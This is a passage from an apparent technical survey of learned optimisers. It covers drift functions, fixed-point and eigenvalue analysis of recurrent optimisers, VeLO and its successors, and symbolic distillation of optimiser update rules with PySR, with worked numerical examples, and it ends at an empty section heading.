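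The best function it found on Ant applies no penalty until $\log r$ has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the improving direction, and then applies a penalty of $|A|(|\log r| - \epsilon)^2$. Like the two-branch formula, this function produces both cautious optimism and rollback. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective's slope with respect to $r$ is 0.73 at $A = 1$ and $r = 1.5$, and for good actions it never falls below about 0.4 times the advantage. For bad actions the slope changes sign at $r \approx 0.6$, close to the 0.56 of the two-branch formula at $A = -1$.

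On MinAtar, the language model's best function had the opposite pattern. It has no penalty for bad actions and strong rollback for good ones, with a slope of about −3.5 at $A = 1$ and $r = 1.5$. Jackson and colleagues saw the same combination at the end of training. The comparison is weak evidence because each function came from only one search, but it suggests that rollback for bad actions suits Ant and similar tasks and is not a general property of good drift functions.

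Heat maps become less useful as the number of inputs grows. Jackson and colleagues also added time as an input to Learned Policy Gradient, a recurrent network that processes a whole sequence of an agent's experience. They plotted policy entropy and update size during training, which showed how agents behaved under the rule but gave no curve to fit. Learned evolution strategies have also moved towards processing sequences. *Evolution Transformer* (2024) describes a model that takes the history of the search as input and outputs the next change to the search distribution. The same ranks can therefore lead to different updates, depending on earlier generations.

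## Analysing learned optimisers that have memory

A heat map can describe a drift function because the same ratio and advantage always give the same penalty. A recurrent optimiser, such as the one Andrychowicz and colleagues trained in 2016, can turn the same gradient into many different parameter changes. Its output also depends on a hidden state, a list of numbers that changes at every step and depends on all the earlier gradients.

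A made-up optimiser whose memory is a single number $h$ is enough to show the problem:

$$h_{k+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_k + 0.1\,g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.1\,h_{k+1}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient for the parameter $x$. When the gradient is 1, the parameter changes by −0.010 if $h = 0$, by −0.050 if earlier gradients have left $h$ at 0.5, and by +0.034 if they have left it at −0.5. So a plot of steps against gradients from a real training run would be a cloud of points, and a curve through the middle would only describe an average over the histories in that run. We could add an axis for $h$, but real recurrent optimisers have dozens or hundreds of such memory values.

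*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) analysed such networks with tools from dynamical systems theory. Some of the researchers had already used these tools on recurrent networks that process language.

### State update and readout

The analysis starts by writing the optimiser as two equations:

$$h^{k+1} = F(h^k, g^k), \qquad x^{k+1} = x^k + w^\top h^{k+1}$$

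The function $F$ updates the state, and the readout weights $w$ turn the state into a parameter change. Each parameter has its own state, but all parameters share $F$ and $w$. In hand-written momentum, the state is one number, with $F(h,g) = \beta h + g$ and $w = -\alpha$. In the learned optimisers, $F$ is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard small recurrent network, and meta-training sets both its weights and $w$.

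The gradient is the only input to these optimisers. They receive no step count, loss value or label for a parameter's layer, so any behaviour that varies with time or layer must come from the state and the gradients.

### The update function

To see what an optimiser does in a particular state, we can hold $h$ fixed and vary only the gradient:

$$\Delta x(g) = w^\top F(h, g)$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this the update function. It is an ordinary curve however many numbers $h$ contains. Its slope, with the sign reversed, is the effective learning rate in that state. They measure the slope at $g = 0$, because the curves they found were straight in the middle and bent only at the ends. Drawing the curve again for other states shows what the memory does, and familiar methods leave recognisable patterns. (RMSProp, in the last row, divides the gradient by the root of a running average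 of its square, as Adam does.)

| Method | Shape of the update function | Effect of changing the state |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | straight line | no state |
| Gradient clipping | line that goes flat beyond a threshold | no state |
| Momentum | straight line | moves the line up or down |
| RMSProp | straight in the middle | makes the line steeper or shallower |

The made-up optimiser has the update function $-0.1\tanh(0.9h + 0.1g)$. At $h = 0$ its effective learning rate is 0.01, and the step never exceeds 0.1, however large the gradient. Moving $h$ away from 0 makes the update at $g = 0$ nonzero and the curve shallower there. A single tanh unit can therefore combine clipping, momentum and a changing learning rate.

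### From eigenvalues to momentum

An update function describes the optimiser at one state, but we also need to know how the state changes. The second tool is to find fixed points, which are states that do not change while the gradient is constant. For a constant gradient $g^*$, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, g^*)$. Maheswaranathan and colleagues find approximate fixed points numerically by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h,g^*) - h\rVert^2$ over $h$.

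Near a fixed point for $g^* = 0$, the state update is approximately linear:

$$h^{k+1} \approx h^* + J(h^k - h^*) + b\,g^k$$

The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, contains the derivatives of every component of the new state with respect to every component of the old one, and $b$ contains the derivatives with respect to the gradient. As it stands, $J$ mixes all the components together. Its eigenvectors separate them. Take a left eigenvector $u_j$, which satisfies $u_j^\top J = \beta_j u_j^\top$, and define $v_j = u_j^\top h$. Multiplying the linear equation by $u_j^\top$ gives

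$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g^k + (1-\beta_j)\,v_j^*, \qquad \alpha_j = u_j^\top b$$

Apart from a constant, this is the momentum update, with the eigenvalue $\beta_j$ as the decay factor. (The paper's appendix has $v + v^*$ instead of $v - v^*$ in an intermediate line, but the error affects only the constant.) So near a fixed point, an optimiser with $N$ numbers of memory behaves like $N$ momentum averages running in parallel. The readout adds them, so a mode matters only if $w$ gives it weight. Researchers had already designed this algorithm by hand, under the name aggregated momentum.

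The made-up optimiser has one mode. Its fixed point is $h^* = 0$, where $J = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. After a single gradient of 1 followed by zeros, the state fades almost exactly as momentum does with $\beta = 0.9$, and each parameter change is a tenth of the state. Changing only the eigenvalue gives the following, in the linear approximation:

| Eigenvalue | Steps until the effect has halved | Total movement of the parameter |
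|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 1 | never | no limit |

If an eigenvalue were above 1, the state would move away from the fixed point. If it is exactly 1, the state stays where the last gradient left it, so every nearby state in that direction is also a fixed point.

### Four optimisers and their baselines

Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained optimisers separately on four tasks:

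- Linear regression with randomly drawn data.
- The Rosenbrock function, $(1-x)^2 + 100(y-x^2)^2$, whose single minimum lies in a curved valley.
- Two moons, a toy problem of separating two crescents of points, with a network of 8,577 parameters.
- Recognition of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with a convolutional network of 82,250 parameters. Only this task had noisy gradients.

The researchers scored each optimiser by its average loss over a short run. Meta-training backpropagated through whole runs of 200 steps, which avoids truncation bias. For comparison, the researchers tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam on each task, trying 2,500 settings per method. The learned optimiser had the lowest average loss on all four tasks, measured over 64 test problems each. However, average loss favours early progress, and on linear regression tuned momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run.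 The analysis covers the best learned optimiser for each task.

### Momentum

On the first three tasks, the hidden states for all parameters and test problems converged to a single fixed point. Nearby states lay roughly along a line, and moving along it raised or lowered the update function, as in momentum. One or two modes of the Jacobian accounted for this behaviour.

The simplest case was an optimiser for linear regression that had received less meta-training. It had one important mode, whose decay factor and learning rate matched the optimal momentum settings for this task, which can be derived mathematically. The researchers then replaced the recurrent network with this mode alone, a momentum equation with two constants, and it behaved almost exactly like the full optimiser.

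After further meta-training, the optimiser beat tuned momentum. That baseline is already the best single momentum mode, so no single mode can reproduce the optimiser at that point. The improvement must come from something else, and the other mechanisms are the obvious candidates.

The optimiser for MNIST was more complicated. Its states ended up at many points along a line, and several modes with different timescales acted as momentum.

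### Soft clipping and built-in schedules

The update functions flattened out for large gradients, which is a gradual version of clipping. How much this matters depends on how large a task's gradients are. Nearly all the gradients on linear regression fell in the straight part of the curve, as did most on the Rosenbrock function, but a small share of the Rosenbrock gradients were large enough to reach the flat part. The Rosenbrock gradient is $(-2, 0)$ at $(0,0)$, in the valley, but $(4002, -1000)$ at $(2,-1)$, a corner of the region where runs began. A learning rate small enough to be safe at the corner would make progress in the valley far too slow. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that clipping lets the optimiser take large steps in the valley without diverging when one of them lands on the steep slope outside.

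For MNIST, the curve bent back instead of levelling off, so the largest gradients produced smaller steps than moderately large ones. This happened in optimisers trained from several random seeds, and the researchers could not explain its purpose.

To look for learning-rate schedules, they set the gradient to zero and let the state evolve by itself. In the linear regression and MNIST optimisers, the state moved from its initial value to a fixed point, and the effective learning rate rose and then fell along the way. This is a warm-up followed by decay, which people often program by hand. The other two optimisers had no clear schedule.

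The gradient is zero while this happens, so the parameter must not move, and the state has to change in directions that don't affect the readout. Our one-number optimiser can't do this, because any change in $h$ also moves $x$. With a second number that has no readout weight, the state could include a kind of clock that scales the response to each gradient. Meta-training sets the clock's speed, which stays the same whether the user wants 200 steps or 20,000.

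### Learning rates along an S-shaped curve

The optimisers also reduced their learning rates after large gradients. To find out how, Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the search for fixed points while holding the gradient at different non-zero values. On the first three tasks, each value gave one fixed point, and together these points formed an S-shaped curve in a two-dimensional projection of the state. Large gradients pull the state towards one end of the curve or the other, depending on their sign, and the update function becomes shallower towards both ends.

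The same thing happens in the one-number optimiser, although its fixed points lie on a straight line:

| Constant gradient | Fixed point $h^*$ | Effective learning rate there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0082 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0049 |

RMSProp also lowers the learning rate after large gradients, but it uses a separate average of squared gradients, which ignores their sign. The sign matters in the made-up optimiser. If the gradient alternates between 10 and −10, the state swings between about 0.5 and −0.5 and the effective learning rate stays at 0.0082, whereas RMSProp would use the same learning rate as for a constant gradient of 10. The experiments held the gradient constant to locate the curve, so they don't show whether the trained optimisers differ from RMSProp in this way.

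The lowest learning rates on the curve were close to the best fixed learning rate for momentum. The researchers hypothesise that momentum has to use a rate that is safe for the occasional huge gradient, while the learned optimiser can use a higher rate the rest of the time. This would explain part of the learned optimiser's advantage.

On MNIST the mechanism was different again. With the gradient at zero, the optimiser had a line of fixed points, and the effective learning rate varied along it. The eigenvalue along the line was about 1, so a parameter's position on it, and with it the learning rate, can persist long after the gradients that put it there.

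The MNIST optimiser also applied much lower effective learning rates to biases than to weights, and higher rates to later layers than to earlier ones. Since the gradient was its only input, it must have distinguished these parameters by their gradients. At the start of training, biases in the later layers had much larger gradients than weights did, which is a plausible signal.

### Which findings are only correlational

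Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the findings about layers and parameter types as "correlative, not causal". The optimiser may respond to some other property that varies with depth in this network.

The other mechanisms have a firmer basis, because the researchers calculated the update functions and fixed points directly from the trained weights. This shows that the saturation and the S-shaped curve exist, but not that they are why the learned optimisers beat tuned Adam, although the paper calls them responsible for the superior performance. One could test this by straightening the ends of the update function, or holding the state near the middle of the S-shaped curve, and training again. The only experiment of this kind is the one with a single momentum mode, and that optimiser only equalled momentum.

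The paper also offers no compact algorithm that combines the mechanisms, and the researchers write that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how those mechanisms fit together. Such an algorithm is difficult to derive because each of the paper's two tools gives only a partial description. Linearisation applies to small movements near one fixed point, so it leaves out clipping and adaptation, which are nonlinear. An update function covers all gradients, but only for one state. A full formula would have to describe every state that a training run passes through, including the path from the initial state, because the schedule depends on that path. The researchers suggested symbolic regression as a next step, and Zheng and colleagues later used it to fit equations to recurrent optimisers.

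### Effects on the trained network

Another approach is to study the optimiser's parameter updates instead of its hidden state. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, meta-trained recurrent optimisers of the 2016 design on small MNIST networks and compared their updates with those of hand-made methods. The learned optimisers' updates were very large at first and gradually came to resemble Adam's. They also contained less extreme noise than the gradients the optimisers received, as one would expect from clipping and averaging.

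The most interesting result concerns symmetry. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero), doubling the weight into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. The loss is constant in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. For an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $c$, with no bias, this means

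$$a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} - c\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c} = 0$$

Take $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, with gradients of 1 and 2. The left side is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$. If we clip both gradients at 1, it becomes $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately, as the recurrent optimisers do, is enough to move the weights in a direction that plain gradient descent would never take.

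Sobotka and colleagues found that the learned optimisers broke such symmetries most strongly at the start of training, when the loss was falling fastest. When they penalised this symmetry breaking during meta-training, the resulting optimisers were much slower. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. However, the penalty measures the absolute size of the violation, so halving every step would halve the penalty. The slowdown may come partly from smaller steps rather than from the loss of a useful direction.

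### Eigenvalues as a design tool

These recurrent optimisers often failed on runs longer than those in meta-training. In Sobotka and colleagues' study, meta-training runs lasted at most 200 steps, and with two of the three network types the loss began to rise after about 500 steps. In *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) used eigenvalues to work out how to prevent this.

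They considered the eigenvalues of training itself instead of those of the hidden state. For one parameter and a quadratic loss with curvature $H$, let the learned part of the optimiser multiply the gradient by $P$ and an added gradient-descent term multiply it by $\alpha$. Without noise, the distance from the minimum is multiplied at each step by

$$A = 1 - (\alpha + P)H$$

Training is stable if $A$ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose $H = 10$ and meta-training has left $P$ slightly wrong, at −0.02. Without the extra term, $A = 1.2$ and training diverges, but setting $\alpha = 0.05$ gives $A = 0.7$, and training converges. The extra term also lowers the upper limit on $P$ from $2/H = 0.2$ to $2/H - \alpha = 0.15$. Harrison and colleagues proved a version of this for many parameters.

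If the optimiser has memory, its state and the parameters have to be stable together. Harrison and colleagues built an optimiser called STAR, whose memory consists of moving averages with decay factors fixed below 1 rather than a trained recurrence. They also added an Adam-like term, normalised the network's output and used strong weight decay in meta-training to keep the learned part small. STAR stayed stable for nearly a hundred times as many steps as in meta-training. The optimiser it was based on had the same kind of memory but diverged, so stable memory alone was not enough.

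In this design, the optimiser's memory is a set of moving averages whose eigenvalues the designer has chosen, so discovering that it has momentum doesn't require a fixed-point search. Meta-training determines only an ordinary function of those averages, and that function is what remains to be analysed.

### VeLO and its successors

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) keeps a trained recurrent network but runs it for each weight tensor (a layer's weight matrix, for example) instead of each parameter. Each tensor's copy of the network has 512 units and generates the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the step for each parameter. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a separate evaluation, lists momentum at several timescales, squared gradients and averages of the loss among VeLO's states and inputs. VeLO therefore did not have to learn momentum during meta-training.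 It also receives the fraction of training completed, so a schedule no longer has to come from the recurrent state changing on its own.

Metz and colleagues studied the learned optimiser's behaviour without examining its internal workings. They measured the size of its steps for each tensor in three small models and found a rapid warm-up and a gradual decay, neither of which they had programmed. Step sizes differed by up to a factor of a million between tensors, more than under any hand-made optimiser they examined. Both observations resemble what Maheswaranathan and colleagues had seen on MNIST, though similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. When Metz and colleagues varied the planned length of training from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss fell sharply just before the end each time, which could not happen if the optimiser's timing depended only on the number of steps taken.

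An experiment on extending finished runs gives more direct evidence that this input matters. Metz and colleagues stopped VeLO partway through 620 tasks and continued in several ways. Letting the step count run past the planned total was the worst option on 52% of tasks. Keeping the state but raising the planned total to include the extra steps was the best option on 49%. Resetting the whole state often caused a large jump in the loss.

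They list reverse-engineering VeLO as an open question and say that understanding what it does is "currently difficult". The 2020 tools would need a lot of adaptation. The recurrent networks for different tensors exchange information, so the search for fixed points would have to cover all of them at once. For a model with 100 tensors, that is 51,200 units, and the number changes with the model. An update function for one parameter would also depend on the loss and on statistics of the rest of its tensor.

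Later designs have mostly returned the familiar mechanisms to hand-written code. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, but it still learned its own schedule, which Moudgil and colleagues later blamed for its failure on large tasks. In its successor, Celo2, the user sets the step size and schedule, moving averages provide the memory, and a formula rescales the output so that every tensor's step has a standard size, however large the gradient and whatever the network has learned. On an image-recognition task, the sizes of the weights and updates changed under Celo2 much as they did under AdamW, while VeLO's were quite different. The researchers attribute this difference to VeLO's meta-training, which rewarded only the final loss.

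In 2026, Huang and colleagues began meta-training by having the learned optimiser imitate a hand-made one. They scored the direction and length of each step separately, and got the best results when direction had 70% of the weight. They then gradually reduced the share of imitation to zero so that the learned optimiser could improve on the one it had imitated. AdamW was the best optimiser to imitate for a network that treats each parameter separately, and Muon was the best for Celo2, which already contains the matrix operation that Muon relies on.

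Finding momentum or a form of learning-rate adaptation in optimisers trained this way would not be surprising, since AdamW has both. It would be more useful to know where the finished optimiser differs from AdamW. The experiments do not show this, because they compare how well models train and not the update functions. They do show that the differences help on some tasks, but Huang and colleagues also report that their optimisers work less well on other model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

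## Fitting equations automatically with symbolic regression

The dynamical analysis of recurrent optimisers found momentum, clipping and schedules, but no single rule that combined them. Symbolic regression searches for the whole rule at once, as a formula that gives the same outputs as the network for the same inputs. It doesn't use the network's weights or hidden state. The search covers the formula's structure as well as its constants, so nobody has to guess in advance that it contains, say, a tanh.

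### Symbolic distillation step by step

Symbolic distillation is symbolic regression with a trained network as the source of the data. For a learned optimiser, the steps are:

1. Train some models with the optimiser, or feed it artificial gradients.
2. Record every input and the parameter change that the network outputs for it.
3. Choose the variables and operators that may appear in a formula.
4. Evolve a population of formulas, scoring each by its squared error on the recorded data.
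5. Fit the constants in the formulas numerically, and return to step 4 until the formulas stop improving.
6. Choose one formula from the best ones of each size.

For step 1, Zheng and colleagues recorded real training runs. Goldie and colleagues later applied the method to reinforcement-learning losses and optimisers. They generated artificial inputs because inputs from real runs can be unevenly distributed. Fitting to real runs favours accuracy where the optimiser usually operates, while artificial inputs can also cover situations it rarely encounters.

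The main reason to train a network first and look for a formula afterwards is that scoring a formula then takes only some arithmetic on a few thousand rows of data. A direct search for update rules has no network to imitate, so it must judge candidates by how well models train with them. Finkelstein and Brum (2026) ran such a search on small benchmarks in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*.

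### How PySR evolves a formula

Goldie and colleagues used PySR, an open-source program described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023). PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for $-0.01\tanh(g)$ has a multiplication at the top, with −0.01 on one branch and tanh on the other, and $g$ below the tanh. By default, PySR measures complexity by counting nodes, so this formula has a complexity of four. Users can make particular operators or constants count for more.

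With the default settings in Cranmer's paper, the search starts from 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas with three nodes each. It draws 12 formulas from a population, usually picks the best of them and mutates a copy. About one time in a hundred, it instead swaps parts between two good formulas (crossover). The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, so that a good formula found early doesn't take over too quickly.

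After 300,000 such changes in each population, PySR simplifies the formulas and fits their constants with BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. Without this fitting, good structures might not survive. If the right answer is $-0.01\tanh(g)$, the candidate $5\tanh(g)$ has the right structure but a large error, and random changes could take a long time to correct the constant. Simplifying after every change would remove useful intermediate formulas, such as Cranmer's example $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$, which equals zero but is one mutation away from $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

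PySR also penalises formulas whose size is already common in the population, so the search keeps working on both short, inaccurate formulas and long, accurate ones. One round over all 40 populations makes about 12 million changes.

### Choosing from the list

The output is a list with the most accurate formula found at each complexity. To recommend one, PySR calculates a score for each formula $j$ on the list from its error and that of the next simpler one:

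$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(\text{error}_j/\text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

*An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes an output table in which the error falls from 0.006296 at complexity 1 to 0.004548 at complexity 2. The second formula's score is $\ln(6.296/4.548) = 0.325$. If the same improvement had needed five more nodes instead of one, the score would have been 0.065. The rule favours the formula that comes just after a sharp drop in error.

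The formula PySR recommends may not be the best one to train with. Goldie and colleagues consistently got better results in reinforcement learning by using the formula with the lowest error instead. But a formula can also be too complex. Zheng and colleagues took equations of complexity 10, 100 and 200 from one learned optimiser (on a scale that counts the variety of operators and the number of variables as well as length) and used each to train an image classifier. The accuracies were 93.5%, 95.4% and 12.0% respectively, where guessing would give 10%. They attribute the last result to overfitting.

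Someone using symbolic regression to understand a network can't tell from the formula alone whether a term reflects what the network computes or is an accident of the fit. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, used PySR to find out what a small language model computes when it adds two three-digit numbers. PySR's list of candidate formulas included the correct one, $x_0 + x_1$, but a longer one with a sine and reciprocals scored better. Tan and colleagues suggest that the extra terms reflect systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, but the terms could also be accidents of the fit.

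### From a recurrent optimiser to an equation

In their first experiment, Zheng and colleagues distilled a recurrent optimiser of the 2016 design, which they had meta-trained on small networks for recognising handwritten digits. They allowed the following operators:

$$+,\ -,\ \times,\ /,\ (\cdot)^2,\ \sqrt{\cdot},\ \exp,\ x^y,\ \tanh,\ \operatorname{asinh},\ \sinh,\ \text{relu},\ \text{erfc}$$

The first eight are the building blocks of hand-made optimisers such as momentum and Adam. The others are common inside neural networks or can limit the size of a step. To let roots and powers accept negative gradients, the researchers redefined them to keep the input's sign, so that $\sqrt{-4}$ means −2. Some of the resulting equations use these redefined operations.

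The variables were the current gradient and the 19 before it, which stand in for the hidden state. This works if the optimiser's memory is short. Momentum gives the latest 20 gradients 88% of its total weight with $\beta = 0.9$, but only 18% with $\beta = 0.99$. Zheng and colleagues scaled all variables to a variance of 1. Their searches used 5,000 rows of data, a population of 200 formulas and 300 iterations.

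One of the resulting equations was

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\, e^{-0.835\,\operatorname{asinh}(t)} \left( \operatorname{erfc}\!\Big( \sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i}) \Big) - 1 \right)$$

The factor in front is a step size that shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. For large $t$, $\operatorname{asinh}(t)$ is close to $\ln(2t)$, so the exponential is roughly $(2t)^{-0.835}$. Each doubling of $t$ then reduces the step size by about 44%.

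| Step $t$ | Largest possible parameter change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0130 |
| 1 | 0.0062 |
| 10 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.00016 |

The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its argument rises. Subtracting 1 gives an S-shaped curve from 1 to −1, so the parameter moves against the gradient by at most the current step size, an effect called soft clipping. The sinh inside erfc makes the curve level off sooner. Without the sum, gradients of 0.1, 1 and 10 at step 0 change the parameter by −0.0015, −0.0117 and −0.0130.

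The sum resembles momentum, but the tanh limits each past gradient to between −1 and 1 before it is added, so one huge gradient can't dominate the next 19 steps. The weights $c_i$ are also free constants, so they don't have to decay geometrically as they do in momentum.

The formula combines the three mechanisms from the 2020 dynamical analysis in one line, but it has no hidden state to track time, so it needs $t$ as a variable. The match is also loose, since equations for the same type of optimiser on two other problems had an R² of only about 0.5.

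### Temporal perception field and mapping complexity

To compare learned optimisers, Zheng and colleagues defined two measures that they calculate from the distilled equations. The temporal perception field is the average age of the gradients in the formula, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

$$\text{TPF} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \frac{|c_i|}{\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} |c_k|}\, i$$

For momentum, $c_i$ is proportional to $\beta^i$. With an unlimited window this gives

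$$\frac{\sum_i i\beta^i}{\sum_i \beta^i} = \frac{\beta/(1-\beta)^2}{1/(1-\beta)} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

which is 9 for $\beta = 0.9$. The average gradient in the update is nine steps old. If we count only the latest 20 gradients, the result is 6.2, so the measure depends on the window. Zheng and colleagues report a value of 25.2 for the 2016 optimiser. A weighted average of ages from 0 to 19 can't exceed 19, so this figure must come from a longer window than their usual 20.

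Mapping complexity is the complexity of the simplest equation whose outputs stay within a chosen distance of the network's. Plain gradient descent scores 1, and the 2016 optimiser, a recurrent network, scores 182.9, averaged over three problems. For momentum, the paper gives the approximation $\tfrac{1}{2} i_0^2$, where $\beta^{i_0} = 0.05$. With $\beta = 0.9$, $i_0$ is 28.4 and the score is about 404, more than twice the 2016 optimiser's. Momentum can be written in one line with two constants, but it scores this high because the equation must include every past gradient separately. An equation that could use the running average as a variable would need one multiplication.

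Zheng and colleagues conclude that, among optimisers with the same inputs, those with higher values of both measures perform better, but the evidence is weak. Two pairs of optimisers fit the pattern, but the better one in each pair had also been meta-trained with an improved procedure. In a third pair, a smaller version of one optimiser had a lower mapping complexity but also a lower average loss than the original, although the losses varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

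### The weighted-tanh rule

The optimiser that Zheng and colleagues chose for large networks has richer inputs. Two of them are $\hat g_t = g_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, the gradient divided by its recent typical size, and $\hat m_t = m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, which is essentially Adam's step without the learning rate. The third, $\hat n_t$, is a variant of $\hat m_t$ that replaces $g_t$ and $g_t^2$ with sums of adjustable powers. From these, symbolic regression produced

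$$\Delta x_t = -\sum_{q \in \{\hat m, \hat g, \hat n\}}\ \sum_{\tau} W_{q,\tau}\, \gamma \tanh\!\left(\frac{q_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

Each term is a soft clip. For values well below $\gamma$, $\gamma\tanh(q/\gamma)$ is almost equal to $q$, and its size never exceeds $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, an input of 0.1 becomes 0.0997 and an input of 3 becomes 0.995. The rule clips recent values of all three inputs this way and adds them up with weights $W$. If only the weight on the latest $\hat m$ is non-zero and $\gamma$ is large, the rule reduces to Adam. The structure is easy to read, but the coefficients are much harder to read because a window of 20 gives 60 weights.

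Zheng and colleagues then kept the formula's structure and made its coefficients trainable again. They had meta-trained the original network in three minutes on a ten-dimensional test function. They re-tuned the distilled formula during one 200-epoch training run of ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, which took less than 20 hours. Re-tuning raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 trained with the formula from 91.3% to 95.4%. The re-tuned formula is a new optimiser, though, and no longer a surrogate equation for the network, because it has the same structure but constants from a different task.

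Re-tuning can't repair an equation with a bad structure. Zheng and colleagues also re-tuned an equation from the 2016 optimiser, which they had also meta-trained on the small test function. The equation's accuracy fell from 13.4% to 10.0%.

### How variables and operators shape the answer

They repeated the meta-training on three different problems to see whether the equations would agree. The optimiser with the three rich inputs gave the weighted-tanh rule every time, with different coefficients. The 2016 optimiser, whose only variables were raw gradients, gave three unrelated structures. One of them, leaving out two tiny terms, was

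$$\Delta x_t = -0.02\, \frac{g_t + 0.4 g_{t-1} + 0.2 g_{t-2}}{\sqrt{g_t^2 + g_{t-1}^2 + g_{t-2}^2}}$$

This is a rough version of Adam that divides a short average of gradients by their recent size. The search had to build the average and the division out of raw gradients. In the other optimiser, the variables already included both, so the formula only had to clip and add those variables. Zheng and colleagues describe their best rule as a simple combination of complex features. An equation may therefore be short only because its variables already contain most of the algorithm. By the paper's convention, Adam has a temporal perception field of 0 because $\hat m_t$ counts as a single current input, although $\hat m_t$ averages over past gradients as momentum does.

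The choice of operators matters in a similar way. For the 2016 optimiser on one problem, Zheng and colleagues ran the search with and without hyperbolic functions. The two equations fitted almost equally well, with R² of 0.54 and 0.53. Both add or subtract a correction depending on whether the last two gradients have the same sign, but the size of the correction depends on four gradients in the first equation and eight in the second. Applying the formula for the temporal perception field to the coefficients in the corrections gives 1.25 for the first and 2.36 for the second. The sign comparison is the more credible finding because it appears in both equations, while the length of the memory depends on which functions the researchers allowed.

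### Why the search grows exponentially

Each additional variable or operator can appear at every position in the tree, so the number of possible formulas multiplies as the tree grows. Even with only the four basic arithmetic operations and no constants, the numbers quickly become very large:

| Nodes in the tree | 1 variable | 20 variables | 380 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1,600 | 577,600 |
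| 5 | 32 | 256,000 | 1.8 billion |
| 7 | 320 | 51 million | 6.7 trillion |
| 9 | 3,584 | 11 billion | 28 quadrillion |

Many of these formulas are equivalent, such as $a+b$ and $b+a$, but the growth is still exponential. With 20 variables, every two additional nodes multiply the count by about 200.

The last column is a real case, in which Goldie and colleagues considered distilling two recurrent algorithms with 19 and 20 inputs per step. A window of 20 steps would have required at least 380 variables, and they decided not to try. Even without recurrence, the search had difficulty with an optimiser that had eight inputs, and with about 20 inputs it returned simple formulas that were almost constant.

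The first equation of Zheng and colleagues has more than 100 nodes, far too many for an exhaustive search. Evolution can still find such a formula because it is a sum that can be built one term at a time, and each correct term lowers the error a little. A formula whose parts lower the error only when all of them are present can't be built up this way.

### Distilling the parts separately

If a network has separate parts, the search can be much smaller. Tan and colleagues give the example of two unknown functions, one inside the other. With $N$ candidates for each, fitting both together means considering $N^2$ combinations (a million for $N = 1{,}000$), while fitting them separately means considering only $2N$ candidates (2,000). However, the network has to keep the functions separate, and without a suitable design it may spread one function over several components.

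Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *OptScientist*, apply this idea to an objective. Their data are observed choices: in situation $x$, someone or something chose $y$. A network learns a score for every possible choice, built from an objective $U$, an inequality constraint $C \le 0$ and an equality constraint $T = 0$:

$$S(x,y) = \lambda_0\, \phi(U) - \lambda_1 \max(C, 0) - \lambda_2 |T|$$

Here $\phi$ is an increasing function and the $\lambda$s are weights. Training raises the scores of the observed choices relative to the alternatives. Ma and colleagues then freeze the network and run symbolic regression on $U$, $C$ and $T$ separately. By default, the formulas may use addition, subtraction and multiplication and have up to 24 nodes. The method selects the simplest formula among those with nearly the lowest error, and it deletes any term in the objective that depends only on $x$. For example,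 the $x^2$ in $x^2 + 3xy - y^2$ adds the same amount to every option $y$, so the best choice is $y = 1.5x$ with or without it. A learned loss can contain similar terms.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 99 problems that they made from physics formulas. With five options per choice, the distilled formula ranked the options perfectly in every test situation on 88 problems. The network's own scores did this on only 31 problems, and symbolic regression applied directly to the choices did it on none. Distillation presumably improved on the network here because the true answers were short formulas, and a short formula can't reproduce the network's small errors. Nobody knows whether a learned optimiser's behaviour also follows a short formula. On the version with continuous choices, the distilled formulas again ranked the options better (78 perfect results), but the network predicted the choice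 probabilities more accurately.

These tests used an objective without constraints, so they don't show how well it works to distill all three parts separately. Ma and colleagues tried that on a central bank's interest-rate decisions. The version with constraints predicted 71.4% of later decisions correctly, compared with 78.6% for a single objective.

### Language models as a source of candidates

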